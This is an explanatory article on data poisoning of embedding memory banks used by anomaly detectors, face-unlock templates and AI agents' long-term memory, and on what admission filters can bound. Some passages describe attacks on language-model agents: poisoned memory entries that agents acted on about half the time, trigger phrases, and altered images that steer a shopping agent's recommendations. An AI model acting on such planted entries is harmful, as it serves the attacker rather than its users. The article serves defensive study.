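# Data poisoning of continually updated embedding memory banks: admission filters and their limits

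## What an embedding memory bank is and what an attacker can reach

An embedding memory bank is a stored collection of numerical representations of images, texts or documents that a running system compares with each new input. Anomaly detectors use such banks to tell familiar inputs from strange ones, AI agents use them to look up what happened in earlier conversations, and phones use them to recognise their owner's face. Many systems add some of the inputs they process to the bank, because inputs change over time. In a data poisoning attack, an attacker exploits this by sending inputs that end up in the bank and change how the system treats later inputs. The main defence is an admission filter, a rule that decides whether a new input enters the bank. Research on how well such filters can work is new, and much of it consists of 2026 preprints with one or two authors.

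### Embeddings, distances and scores

An encoder is a trained model, usually a neural network, that turns an input into a fixed-length list of numbers, called the input's embedding vector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) takes embeddings from the next-to-last layer of an image classifier. The network it uses for small photographs gives 512 numbers per picture. Training moves the embeddings of similar inputs closer together, so a photograph of a truck should land near other trucks and far from a handwritten digit. This does not always happen, and attackers exploit the exceptions. In feature-space mimicry, they make an input whose embedding is close to those of accepted inputs even though its content is entirely different.

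The closeness of two embeddings is measured by Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (10, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1 but a Euclidean distance of 9. Most of the detectors discussed here first scale every embedding to length 1. Then ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b), so both measures rank an input's neighbours in the same order. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) rely on this in *OODD* to replace Euclidean distance with cosine similarity, which is faster to compute.

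The k-nearest-neighbour score of an input is its distance to the k-th closest entry in the bank, so a high score means the input is far from what the bank contains. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With k this large, one stray entry cannot make a new input look familiar. The operator flags inputs whose score exceeds a threshold, which can be set without any examples of outliers. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes the score of every reference embedding and sets the threshold at the value that a chosen share α of these scores exceeds. With α = 5%, the threshold should flag about one legitimate input in twenty, provided that new legitimate inputs resemble the reference data.

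Suppose a detector flags any input that scores above 0.18. It gives four legitimate inputs the scores 0.09, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.21, and three outliers the scores 0.15, 0.33 and 0.43. It therefore flags one of the four legitimate inputs, a false-positive rate of 25%, and two of the three outliers, a true-positive rate of 67%. Both rates change with the threshold, unlike the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random legitimate input. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. In this example, the outlier scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

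In these definitions a "positive" is an alarm, but benchmark papers often use the word for a normal input. Sun and colleagues do this, so their "FPR95" is the share of outliers that pass when the threshold lets 95% of normal inputs pass. On CIFAR-10 that share averaged 29% over five collections of outliers. It fell to 11% when they trained the encoder with a contrastive objective, which explicitly pulls images of the same class together. With photographs from the related collection CIFAR-100 as outliers, the better encoder still let 39% through, although nobody had designed those photographs to pass.

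### The update loop

A bank that holds only normal examples carries no information about outliers. *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with two overlapping bell curves, one for normal inputs centred on 0 and a narrower one for outliers centred on 2. A threshold of 1.96, chosen using only the normal inputs, misses nearly half of the outliers. An operator who also had some outliers could lower the threshold to 1.35, which would catch 90% of outliers and still pass 91% of normal inputs. The paper's detector, AdaODD, collects outliers from its own input stream without anyone labelling them.

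For each new input, the system computes an embedding and scores it against the bank. It then applies the admission rule, which may be stricter than the rule for raising an alarm. If the input qualifies, the system stores the embedding, evicting an old entry if the bank is full.

A small invented bank illustrates the loop. Its embeddings are two-dimensional with length 1, so an angle specifies each one, and the distance between two embeddings θ degrees apart is 2 sin(θ/2). The bank holds five entries, initially normal examples at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 degrees, in order of age. An embedding's score is its distance to the second-nearest entry. An embedding that scores 0.18 or less counts as normal and replaces the oldest entry.

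| Input, in order of arrival | Score against the starting bank | Score against the bank at that moment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24° | 0.157 | 0.157 | stored, 0° leaves |
| 30° | 0.261 | 0.174 | stored, 5° leaves |
| 34° | 0.330 | 0.174 | stored, 10° leaves |
| 40° | 0.433 | 0.174 | stored, 15° leaves |

The starting bank would have rejected three of these four inputs. Each of those three got in because earlier inputs had moved the edge of the accepted region. Only one of the operator's five examples remains, the one at 20 degrees, and a legitimate input at 5 degrees now scores 0.330 and triggers an alarm. The operator can't tell from these numbers whether the four new inputs came from an attacker or from a legitimate population whose habits had changed.

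Real systems vary every step. AdaODD starts with the embeddings of its training data and adds inputs that it classifies with high confidence as either outliers or normal. It stores both kinds in one bank, leaves out uncertain inputs and never evicts entries. Storing outliers in the same bank requires a correction, as an example from Zhang and colleagues shows. The bank holds entries at (0, 0) and (1, 1), k = 1, and any distance above 1 triggers an alarm. An outlier at (2, 2) is 1.4 away from its nearest neighbour, so it triggers the alarm. If the bank also holds an earlier outlier at (2.5, 2.5), the distance drops to 0.7 and the alarm isn't triggered. AdaODD therefore multiplies distances to stored outliers by a weight greater than 1. But the weight depends on AdaODD's own classification, so an outlier that it misclassifies as normal is stored with weight 1 and lowers the scores of nearby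 inputs, just as in the uncorrected example.

Yang and colleagues keep outliers in a separate bank. Once it is full, a new input enters only if it looks more abnormal than the most normal-looking entry, which it replaces. They measure abnormality against a fixed bank of normal examples, so earlier admissions cannot change a new input's score. Earlier admissions do set the threshold that the score must exceed, and in a full bank each replacement can only raise it. *Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection via Test-Time Calibration with Dual Dynamic Dictionaries* (2025) describes a detector for graph data (networks of nodes and links) that maintains one bank of normal examples and one of outliers. The detector deliberately fills both with borderline cases, which best mark the boundary between normal examples and outliers but are presumably also the inputs it misjudges most often.

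### Four kinds of bank

A bank of normal examples typically screens inputs to a classifier. The classifier receives inputs close to the bank's entries, and a person reviews the rest. If an outlier or an attacker-made input is wrongly added to the bank, the attacker benefits because later inputs near that entry also pass as normal.

A bank of outliers holds examples of what the system should flag. Yang and colleagues give the example of the early weeks of an epidemic, when doctors need to collect the features of a disease that no training set contains. On CIFAR-100, their bank cut the share of missed outliers from 54% to 25% when the outliers were very unlike the normal data, but only from 61% to 57% when they were similar to it. A wrong entry in such a bank is a legitimate input stored as an outlier, and it makes the system more likely to flag other legitimate inputs.

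An attacker who wants forged documents to pass therefore tries to get forgeries into a bank of normal examples, but is better off keeping them out of a bank of outliers. A forgery stored among outliers is a correct entry and helps to catch the next one.

Whether a bank stores outliers or normal examples matters for any certificate, a proved bound that holds for every attack within stated assumptions. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, proves a limit on how fast wrong entries can enter a bank of outliers, whatever the attacker sends. Its filter tests each candidate against a clean reserve, a fixed sample of legitimate inputs collected before deployment, using conformal p-values (roughly, the candidate's rank among the reserve's scores). The wrong entries in such a bank are legitimate inputs, which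 the attacker does not produce and whose scores the attacker cannot alter, so the bound does not depend on what the attacker does. The argument does not apply to a bank of normal examples, because the attacker produces the wrong entries there.

Even where the bound holds, an attack can succeed while the bank stays clean. Balachandran moved outliers part of the way towards their nearest neighbours in the clean reserve. The detector caught 61.5% of the outliers before they were moved, 21.6% when they were moved a quarter of the way, and 0.4% when they were moved three quarters of the way. From a quarter of the way onwards, the bank of outliers contained no wrong entries, because the disguised outliers no longer looked abnormal enough to enter it.

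An attacker who wants disruption rather than concealment could try to make legitimate inputs trigger alarms by adding entries near a group of them to a bank of outliers. The entries would have to be far enough from the clean reserve to pass the filter but close enough to the group to do harm, which may leave little room. Balachandran's count of wrong entries would not include them, because an attacker-made outlier by definition belongs in that bank.

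A retrieval store returns the k entries with the highest cosine similarity to a query, and a language model receives them as context. The store does not classify entries as normal or abnormal. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes the long-term memory of AI agents this way and names Mem0, MemGPT and A-MEM as examples. An attacker writes a poisoned entry to steer the model, and wants it to be close to future queries rather than to other entries. The attack succeeds if the entry is among the k results and the agent then acts on it. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, Gowda reports that the agent acted on retrieved poisoned entries 48% of the time. A single poisoned entry can affect every related query in later sessions.

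Attackers can poison memory with images as well as text. In *Visual Inception*, Qian (2026) attacked a simulated shopping agent that stores the pictures its users upload. An altered lifestyle photograph stays in memory until the user asks for something relevant, such as office furniture. The agent then retrieves the photograph and recommends the product the attacker wants to promote. The attack succeeded in 82% of cases against the undefended agent, counting only successes that Qian could trace to the poisoned memory.

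A biometric template is the set of embeddings a device stores when its owner enrols, in effect a bank of normal examples for one person. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) reports, citing Apple's documentation, that Face ID adds a new sample after a successful match of sufficient quality, and also after a failed match if the correct passcode promptly follows. Microsoft's Windows Hello asks for the PIN or password before any update. A wrong entry is a sample from another person, or one crafted to lie between that person's face and the owner's. With enough such entries, the attacker can unlock the device with an unaltered face. Earlier attacks replaced the owner's template, which locked the owner out and gave them a reason to re-enrol. The attack in *Biometric Backdoors* aims to make the device accept both the attacker and the owner, so nothing prompts the owner to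 re-enrol.

### What the attacker controls, knows and can spend

In the usual threat model, the attacker can add inputs through the normal channel but cannot edit or delete entries, change the encoder or tamper with other people's inputs. Lovisotto and colleagues use the strictest version, in which the attacker must stand in front of the camera in specially printed glasses. They reason that phones keep templates in protected hardware, and that anyone able to feed in digital images could impersonate the owner without poisoning the templates.

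For agent memory, Gowda distinguishes three levels of access. With write access, the attacker can put any text into the store. With query access, the attacker can only talk to the agent and hope that it saves something useful to the attack. At the weakest level, the attacker has a single interaction, with content fixed in advance. An assumption that these levels leave unstated can determine the result. Gowda re-ran AgentPoison, a 2024 attack that needs write access, and found the poisoned entry in the results for 25% of targeted queries. When the queries also contained the attack's specified trigger phrase, the figure was 100%. The 25% figure applies to an attacker who can write to the memory but cannot get the phrase into the victim's queries.

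An attacker may know the encoder, the filter or the contents of the bank. Attacks succeed less often when the attacker doesn't know the encoder, but the size of the drop varies widely. Qian's altered images succeeded in 81% of cases on the encoders used to make them and in 69% on other encoders, while the success rate of the attack on face templates fell from over 70% to around 15%. Gowda and Balachandran both assume that the attacker knows the filter fully, which is the safe assumption for a defence. The bank's contents are harder to obtain. The attacker in Lovisotto and colleagues' work has one photograph of the owner and does not know the stored template. Qian describes an attacker who cannot modify the bank, but the formula for crafting the image sums over the bank's entries, so the attacker needs those entries or a good substitute for them.

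Attackers also differ in how much control they have over the embeddings they add. Balachandran lets the attacker choose embeddings directly. A real attacker has to find an image or text that produces the desired embedding, and sometimes none exists. A bound proved against Balachandran's attacker therefore also holds for a real one, but an attack that works with directly chosen embeddings may fail with real images or text.

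The attacker's budget is a number of inputs or a share of the stream. That share is called the contamination rate, and it is easy to confuse with the contaminated fraction, which is the share of the bank's entries that do not belong there. Suppose an attacker sends 100 of 10,000 inputs, a contamination rate of 1%. A strict filter admits the most typical 5% of the 9,900 legitimate inputs, or 495, and all 100 of the attacker's, because the attacker has made them typical. The attacker's inputs are then 17% of the new entries. Where the system penalizes failed attempts, the attacker is limited by the number of attempts. Face ID, for example, asks for the passcode after five failed attempts.

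### Contamination without an attacker, and poisoned encoders

Banks can also fill with the wrong entries when nobody is attacking them. If a rule adds the most suspicious-looking share of every batch to a bank of outliers, it will add legitimate inputs whenever a batch contains no outliers. In Balachandran's experiments, where outliers made up 1% of the stream and arrived in bursts, legitimate inputs soon made up more than 90% of such a bank. The experiments used simplified detectors related to the published ones. The simplified detectors admit a fixed share of each batch and score candidates against the bank they would join, whereas AdaODD uses thresholds and Yang and colleagues score against a fixed bank. The 90% result therefore applies to that type of rule and does not show that the two published systems fail as badly.

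Mistakes of this kind follow the statistics of the stream, so an operator can measure them in a trial run. An attacker looks for the inputs the filter handles worst, and a low contaminated fraction in the trial is little evidence of how the filter will perform on those inputs.

Poisoning the bank is a different attack from poisoning the encoder, which requires access to the encoder's training data or weights. Lovisotto and colleagues assume the attacker has neither, because the manufacturer trains the network before the phone is sold. An operator who finds the bad entries in a bank can delete them without changing the encoder. A corrupted encoder maps inputs to the wrong embeddings, which affects every bank built on it. It also affects a clean reserve, because the distances to the reserve's samples are wrong even if all the samples are legitimate.

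## How much contamination it takes to change a decision

The fraction of a memory bank that is contaminated is a poor guide to whether any single decision will change, because a nearest-neighbour score depends only on the entries closest to the input.

### Ten entries in a bank of any size

A k-nearest-neighbour detector with threshold τ accepts an input as normal when at least k entries in its bank of normal examples lie within distance τ of the input. If c legitimate entries already lie within τ of the attacker's chosen point, the attacker must add k − c more. For an outlier in an empty region, c is 0, so the attacker must add all k.

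With k = 10, ten well-placed entries are enough to determine the verdict. They make up 1% of a bank of 1,000 and 0.01% of a bank of 100,000. If all ten sit at nearly the same point, every later input within τ of that point also passes. A retrieval store has the same weakness, since ten documents can fill all ten places in a query's results.

A larger bank does require the attacker to aim slightly more accurately, though not to add more entries. The bank's legitimate entries lie closer together, so an operator who recalibrates will choose a smaller τ. If the embeddings vary in about 20 independent directions, the distance to the tenth neighbour is roughly inversely proportional to the twentieth root of the bank's size, so a hundredfold larger bank lowers τ by about a fifth.

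A score that averages over the whole bank can require the attacker to control a large share of the entries. Suppose an input passes when its mean cosine similarity to all entries is at least 0.6. The outlier the attacker wants admitted has a similarity of 0.2 to each legitimate entry and 1 to each entry the attacker adds. If the attacker's entries make up a share p of the bank, the mean is 0.2 + 0.8p, so the outlier passes only when p is at least one half.

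| | Bank of 1,000 | Bank of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the bank that ten entries make up | 1% | 0.01% |
| Verdict of the tenth-neighbour score after ten entries | passes | passes |
| Mean similarity after ten entries | 0.208 | 0.20008 |
| Entries needed to pass on mean similarity | 500 | 50,000 |

For the averaging score, the contaminated fraction is the right thing to measure. But averages describe small groups badly, a problem Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) encountered in *SoftPatch* when they cleaned a bank of photographs of manufactured parts. One version of their filter fitted a single bell-shaped distribution to each image position. On screws, which lie at varying angles, the resulting detector had an AUROC of 0.475, slightly worse than guessing. A version that compared each entry with its local neighbours reached 0.960.

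Raising k reduces the effect of each stray entry but can cause false alarms on small legitimate groups. Goodge et al. (2022), in *ARES*, found that detection gets worse as anomalies enter the neighbour sets of more test inputs, and that a larger k weakens the effect of each anomaly. In *Beyond Known Fakes* (2025), a detector of AI-generated images did badly with k = 1, because a stray entry could make a fake look close to the real photographs, but its accuracy was stable for every k from 10 to 50. No attacker placed the stray entries in these experiments, however, and an attacker who knows that k is 50 can send 50 entries. With k = 50, a legitimate group of 30 entries far from everything else will also trigger alarms indefinitely unless it grows.

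An operator could also let k grow with the bank. Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo study a score of this kind in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection* (2019). The score averages the distances to the nearest points, whose number is a fixed share of the data, and their analysis assumes that a given fraction of the data comes from an arbitrary source. If k is always 1% of the bank, the attacker needs ten entries in the small bank and 1,000 in the large one, which is the same fraction of each. But a legitimate group must then also make up about 1% of the bank before its members pass.

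Poisoned entries can also change a decision without being among the query's nearest neighbours, which *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) calls indirect influence. In a detector, this can happen through the threshold if the operator computes it from the scores of all the entries.

### Why selecting for coverage keeps the contamination

*Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021) introduced PatchCore, an inspection detector that divides each photograph into small patches and stores an embedding of each one. It scores a new patch by its distance to the nearest stored embedding (k = 1), so a single stored defect can make a similar defect look normal. A few thousand photographs produce millions of patches, too many to search quickly, so PatchCore keeps only a coreset, a small subset chosen so that every original patch has a stored one nearby.

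The procedure chooses the subset greedily, at each step adding the patch farthest from everything already selected. Suppose there are 100 patches on a line, with 98 normal ones between 0 and 1 and two defects at 5 and 9. Starting from 0, the procedure picks 9 and then 5, so two of the three stored entries are defects, although defects were 2% of the candidates. It picks them because each covers a new region, while another normal patch would add almost no coverage. The same rule would have kept two rare but good patches at those positions.

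Jung, Park and colleagues (2025), in *TailedCore*, found this with product classes that had only a few training photographs. Farthest-first selection favoured patches from these rare classes as well as defects, and a filter that discarded the 15% most unusual patches removed most of the rare classes along with the defects. Their remedy uses embeddings of whole photographs, which a small defect barely changes, to estimate how many photographs show the same product, and then puts the rare products back. It assumes that every photograph of a rare product is normal, so an attacker might get past it with photographs that resemble a small new product line.

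Random selection can help to find the contamination. Safarov, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection*, draw 100 random subsets, each with a tenth of the patches, and average each patch's distance to its nearest entry across the subsets. A defect patch that resembles no other patch has a match only in the one subset in ten that contains it, while normal patches nearly always have one. Safarov and colleagues prove that, under a regularity condition, defects lie farther from such subsets on average. With further training steps, their detector reached an AUROC of 0.992 on MVTec AD, a standard collection of inspection photographs, even though 40% of the training photographs were defective. This defence also depends on local counts. A patch with 50 near-copies in the pool has at least one of them in 99.5% of the subsets, so an attacker can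 make a patch look normal by sending enough copies.

The harm a stored defect does to detection depends on how closely later inputs resemble it. Jiang and colleagues added defective photographs to MVTec AD at a noise ratio of 10% and tested PatchCore in two ways. With the same contamination in both tests, AUROC was 0.984 when the test left out the added photographs and 0.683 when it included them. For hazelnuts it dropped from 0.998 to 0.441. Defects usually differ more from one another than from normal surfaces, so a stored scratch does little to help a dent pass. It does help a similar scratch pass, and an attacker will design later inputs to be similar. Selecting the stored patches at random raised AUROC in the harsher test to 0.896, but that version also kept only 1% of the patches instead of 10%, which may account for part of the difference.

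The contaminated fraction doesn't predict harm across systems either. In Balachandran's experiments, AUROC fell by 0.163 on average when more than 90% of the entries in the outlier banks were wrong. PatchCore's AUROC fell by nearly twice as much, 0.309, in the harsher test at 10% noise.

### The cleanest memory was not the most accurate

In their August 2026 preprint *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection*, Chae, Wang and Qin measured how much contamination the selection step draws into the memory bank and what happens when a filter removes it. They used all 15 product categories of MVTec AD and all 12 of VisA, a similar collection. In each category they added defective photographs until these made up 5% of the training images, left those photographs out of the test, and repeated the experiment with three different draws. They counted a patch as contaminated if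 it covered at least one defective pixel. The two detectors were PatchCore with the WideResNet-50 encoder and ProCon with the DINOv2 encoder. ProCon compares a patch with a weighted blend of nearby entries.

When farthest-first selection kept 1% of all patches in the memory, contaminated patches were on average 16 to 41 times as common there as among the candidates. Random selection gave a ratio of about 1. In one draw with VisA and DINOv2, 0.09% of the candidates were contaminated but 3.9% of the memory was, and the memory contained 44% of all contaminated patches. When Chae and colleagues ran farthest-first selection within each photograph separately, the ratio fell to about 3. Most of the effect therefore comes from patches competing across photographs, where a defect is rare.

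Chae and colleagues prove that 0.6% to 6.3% of the contaminated entries, depending on the setting, are unavoidable for any selection that covers the data as closely. Their bound does not show whether the rest were avoidable.

As the memory grows, the contaminated fraction falls but the number of contaminated patches rises. For VisA with DINOv2, the ratio fell from 88 at a memory size of 0.1% to 7.7 at 10%, so the contaminated fraction fell about elevenfold. Multiplying each ratio by its memory size gives the share of all contaminated patches that the memory holds, which rose from 9% to 77%. The larger memory therefore held nearly nine times as many defect patches for later defects to match, although an operator who watched only the fraction would conclude that it was safer.

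The cleaning method CleanCon checks how well patches from other photographs can reproduce each photograph's patches. It builds 20 banks, each from a random fifth of the training photographs, and scores each photograph only against banks that exclude it. The score is an average over the photograph's worst-reproduced 0.5% of patches, which is about four patches. CleanCon then discards the half of the photographs with the highest scores and fills a memory of the original size from the rest.

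Chae and colleagues compared memories with and without cleaning in 12 matched runs, with three draws for each combination of two collections and two detectors. In all 12, cleaning raised pixel-level average precision, a 0-to-100 measure of how well the detector ranks defective pixels above normal ones.

| Collection and encoder | Contaminated fraction of memory before cleaning | After cleaning | Gain in average precision | Further gain from keeping 80% of photographs instead of 50% |
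|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD, WideResNet-50 | 6.5% | 0% | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| MVTec AD, DINOv2 | 9.5% | 0% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| VisA, WideResNet-50 | 3.7% | 0.003% | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| VisA, DINOv2 | 4.7% | 0.002% | 4.3 | 2.3 |

These gains are averages over product categories. Cleaning helped in only 89 of the 162 comparisons by category and draw, which means large improvements in some categories outweighed losses in others.

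In the last column of the table, keeping 80% of the photographs beat keeping 50% in all 12 runs, although it let more contamination into the memory in 11 of them. A likely reason is that discarding half of the photographs also discards useful normal ones. In a test on clean data from six categories, discarding half by the same rule lowered average precision by 0.9 points. But drawing a memory of the same size from more normal photographs did not improve average precision. Chae and colleagues suggest that it may matter which normal patches survive and how they are arranged.

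The contaminated fraction was below 0.15% in all these cleaned memories, far less than without cleaning, so the result compares very clean memories with slightly less clean ones and does not show that contamination is harmless. The test also excluded the added photographs, so it largely missed the harm that Jiang and colleagues found when later defects matched stored ones. An operator who expects only accidental contamination can reasonably accept a little more of it to keep rare normal examples. Average precision over unrelated defects is the wrong test against an attacker because it does not measure the harm from defects that match stored ones.

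### Same fraction, different contamination

A clean reserve can also be contaminated if someone collects it carelessly. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) tested this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* for a detector of backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and later activates with a trigger in the input. The detector compares each input with a trusted set of legitimate examples, without using embeddings. It takes about 2,000 slightly altered versions of the model and records how far each version departs from the original answer on each input. If the model processes two inputs in the same way, these departures should rise and fall together, so the detector treats an input as suspicious when its departures correlate weakly with those of the trusted set.

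The test used a CIFAR-10 classifier with a backdoor triggered by a faint pattern blended into the picture. Keenan and colleagues contaminated the trusted set either with pictures carrying this trigger or with pictures carrying a different one, a slight warping. The table gives the AUROC for two ways of combining the correlations. One averages them over the whole trusted set, and the other averages them within each class and takes the highest average.

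| Contamination of the trusted set | Overall average, same trigger | Overall average, different trigger | Highest class average, same trigger | Highest class average, different trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| 1% | 0.979 | 0.984 | 0.988 | 0.997 |
| 2% | 0.971 | 0.983 | 0.968 | 0.997 |
| 5% | 0.931 | 0.983 | 0.878 | 0.997 |

When the contaminating pictures carry the same trigger as the attacker's test inputs, both activate the same mechanism in the model, so they correlate, and the attack looks more like trusted data. Pictures with the other trigger do not activate that mechanism, so the gap between legitimate and attacked inputs remains, as Keenan and colleagues explain. The attacker had trained this classifier to respond only to the blended pattern, so the warped pictures probably activated no backdoor. A classifier with two working backdoors would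 have been a harder test.

The class-based score works better than the other score when the trusted set is clean, but worse when 5% of the set is contaminated. This may be because the contaminated pictures are concentrated in one class. The trusted set holds 2,500 pictures in ten classes, so 5% is 125 pictures, and the backdoor makes the classifier assign all of them to the same class. If the detector groups pictures by the classifier's output, these 125 make up about a third of that class's group, and taking the highest class average selects the group that favours the attacker.

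### What a defender should bound

If a filter guarantees that at most 1% of a bank of 100,000 entries is wrong, up to 1,000 entries can still be wrong. At k = 10, that is enough to let outliers pass in 100 separate regions. A limit of fewer than ten wrong entries in the whole bank would be stronger, because an outlier could then pass only if legitimate entries lay within τ of it. But few banks that update for months could stay within that limit.

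For a nearest-neighbour score, the filter has to limit the number of wrong entries within τ of any given point. The operator does not know which entries are wrong, so the limit has to apply to all recent ones. To keep fewer than k recent entries within τ of any point, the filter can refuse a new entry whenever k − 1 other recent entries already lie within 2τ of it. This works because two entries within τ of the same point are at most 2τ apart. The rule also holds back legitimate newcomers, who will keep triggering alarms until a person confirms them.

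Such a cap protects outliers in regions that were empty to begin with. But a point at the edge of the normal region may already have nine legitimate entries within τ, and a single wrong entry then changes the verdict. PatchCore uses k = 1, so a single wrong entry within τ can change the verdict anywhere. The contaminated fraction is still the right measure for scores that average over the bank, and it also matters for thresholds computed from the bank and for audits that fail above a certain level of contamination.

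## How the contaminated fraction grows when a bank judges its own new entries

A detector that fills its own bank of outliers has no labels to check itself against, so its mistakes become examples for later decisions. Once it has stored a legitimate invoice as an outlier, similar invoices look more suspicious and are more likely to enter the bank too. The contaminated fraction depends on the errors that the admission rule makes even with a clean bank and on the further errors that each stored error causes. Balachandran, whose July 2026 preprint models this process, emphasises the further errors, but the preprint's own measurements suggest that the admission rule's initial errors matter more when outliers are rare.

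### How AdaODD and OODD choose their entries

AdaODD, the 2023 detector of Zhang and colleagues, averages an input's weighted distances to its k nearest entries and sets the alarm threshold so that 95% of legitimate inputs pass. Using a margin γ of at least 1, it adds an input to the bank as an outlier if the average distance exceeds γ times the threshold, and as a normal example if the average is below the threshold divided by γ.

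On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, Zhang and colleagues set γ to 1. At that setting, the bank stores every input as either legitimate or an outlier, and it wrongly stores about 5% of legitimate inputs as outliers. In a stream of 10,000 inputs with 100 outliers, that would be 495 legitimate inputs against at most 100 outliers, so at least 83% of the entries stored as outliers would be wrong. A wider margin admits fewer errors but also fewer outliers. When they raised γ from 1.0 to 1.2, the share of missed outliers rose from 16% to 38%, compared with 54% without any updates.

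Those tests could not reveal this kind of contamination, because the streams contained only outliers, so everything AdaODD stored as an outlier was one. Zhang and colleagues recognised the problem and also ran shuffled mixtures of outliers and legitimate CIFAR-10 pictures, with a stricter margin of 1.5. The share of missed outliers hardly changed. With texture photographs as outliers, for example, it was 15.0% instead of 15.8%. But they mixed in whole collections of outliers, so outliers were far more common than one in a hundred.

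In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a different score, which weighs an input's distances to stored outliers against its distances to normal examples. With a sample of real outliers supplied in advance, the AUROC was 0.998. When the detector had to fill the bank with outliers itself, the AUROC fell to 0.018, so it ranked almost every outlier as more normal than almost every legitimate input. The researchers attribute this to the lack of stored outliers at the start and to legitimate inputs stored by mistake, but they did not separate the two causes.

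OODD (Yang and colleagues, CVPR 2025) keeps suspected outliers in a queue of limited length, from 128 entries for CIFAR-10 to 2,048 for ImageNet. Errors already in the queue do not affect how it ranks new candidates. Yang and colleagues found that very long queues collected more legitimate inputs and worsened outlier detection. In a test on a stream of 10,000 legitimate pictures and 100 outliers in random order, the AUROC settled within the first ten batches. Because that stream had only 100 outliers, a queue of 2,048 entries filled from it would be at least 95% legitimate inputs.

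Errors in such a queue can be temporary, because an outlier that looks more abnormal than nearly all legitimate inputs pushes out a less abnormal entry. At a contamination rate of 1%, enough outliers to fill the queue will have arrived after about 205,000 inputs. Until then, Yang and colleagues' theoretical argument for the queue may not apply, since it assumes a minimum share of true outliers among the entries. That minimum is more than half if the theorem's two weighting constants are equal.

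### A quota forces errors

Balachandran's simplified rule for banks of outliers fills a fixed quota from every batch, even if the batch contains no outliers. Suppose each batch has 100 inputs, the quota is ten, and the detector ranks every outlier above every legitimate input. The table shows the share of all admissions that are legitimate inputs, which don't belong in the bank.

| Contamination rate | Outliers spread evenly over the batches | Outliers in bursts that fill whole batches |
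|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 99% |
| 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 0% | 90% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% |

If outliers make up 1% of inputs and are evenly spaced, each batch contains one outlier but fills ten places in the bank, so the other nine go to legitimate inputs. Bursts make this worse, because a batch full of outliers still adds only ten entries, while every other batch adds ten errors. These errors occur even without feedback from the bank, and improving the encoder would not remove them. A real detector would make more errors because it ranks inputs imperfectly.

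### The bank as an urn

Suppose a bank of outliers holds 200 entries, 20 of which are legitimate inputs, so its contaminated fraction ρ is 10%. The detector admits 50 more inputs, 40 of them legitimate. The bank now has 60 wrong entries out of 250, and ρ has risen to 24%. In general:

new fraction = old fraction + (number admitted / new bank size) × (wrong share of admissions − old fraction)

In the example, the new fraction of wrong entries is 0.10 + (50/250) × (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.24. The rule follows from counting entries. If a bank of n entries, m of them wrong, admits A inputs, w of them wrong, the new fraction is (m + w)/(n + A). Subtracting the old fraction, m/n, leaves A/(n + A) × (w/A − m/n), which is the second term of the rule. The rule therefore holds for any bank that only grows.

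Each batch therefore moves the bank's contaminated fraction towards the fraction of newly admitted entries that are wrong. The steps get smaller as the bank grows. Admitting 50 entries closed 20% of the gap between the two fractions in the bank of 200, but would close 0.5% of it in a bank of 10,000.

To predict where the contaminated fraction ρ ends up, Balachandran has to make an assumption about the admission kernel q(ρ), the expected share of wrong entries among the next admissions when the fraction is ρ. A bank that follows such a kernel is a generalized Pólya urn, a model in which someone repeatedly adds balls of two colours to an urn and the chance of each colour depends on the mix already inside. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) reviews one family of these models and applies them to contaminated memories, with the caution that their conditions may not describe a particular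 memory system.

The simplest kernel is a straight line, q(ρ) = a + bρ, capped at 1, where ρ is the contaminated fraction of the bank and q(ρ) is the fraction of its next admissions that are wrong. The intercept a is the fraction of admissions that would be wrong if the bank were clean. The slope b measures feedback. When ρ rises by ten percentage points, q(ρ) rises by 10b points. Balachandran's detector has this feedback because it gives an input a higher score the more similar it is to the bank of outliers, so a legitimate input stored there raises the scores of legitimate inputs near it.

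The contaminated fraction ρ stops changing, on average, when it equals the share of new admissions that are wrong. For b < 1, solving a + bρ = ρ gives the equilibrium ρ* = a/(1 − b), capped at 1. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the bank settles at 20% wrong entries, twice the error rate of a clean bank. With b = 0.8 it settles at 50%, and with b = 0.9 at 100%. If b is 1 or more and a is above zero, the wrong share of admissions exceeds the current fraction until the bank is entirely wrong. Balachandran therefore compares b to the reproduction number of an epidemic, the average number of new infections that each infection causes.

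### What the convergence theorem assumes

Balachandran proves that the contaminated fraction converges with probability 1 to the set of values where q(ρ) = ρ. If these values are isolated, the fraction converges to one of them. It does not converge to an unstable value, from which small deviations grow, as long as admissions near that value remain random.

The proof treats each update as a step towards q(ρ) plus a chance error. The step sizes shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum is infinite, so the bank can always move far enough to reach an equilibrium. The sum of their squares is finite, so the chance errors eventually stop affecting it.

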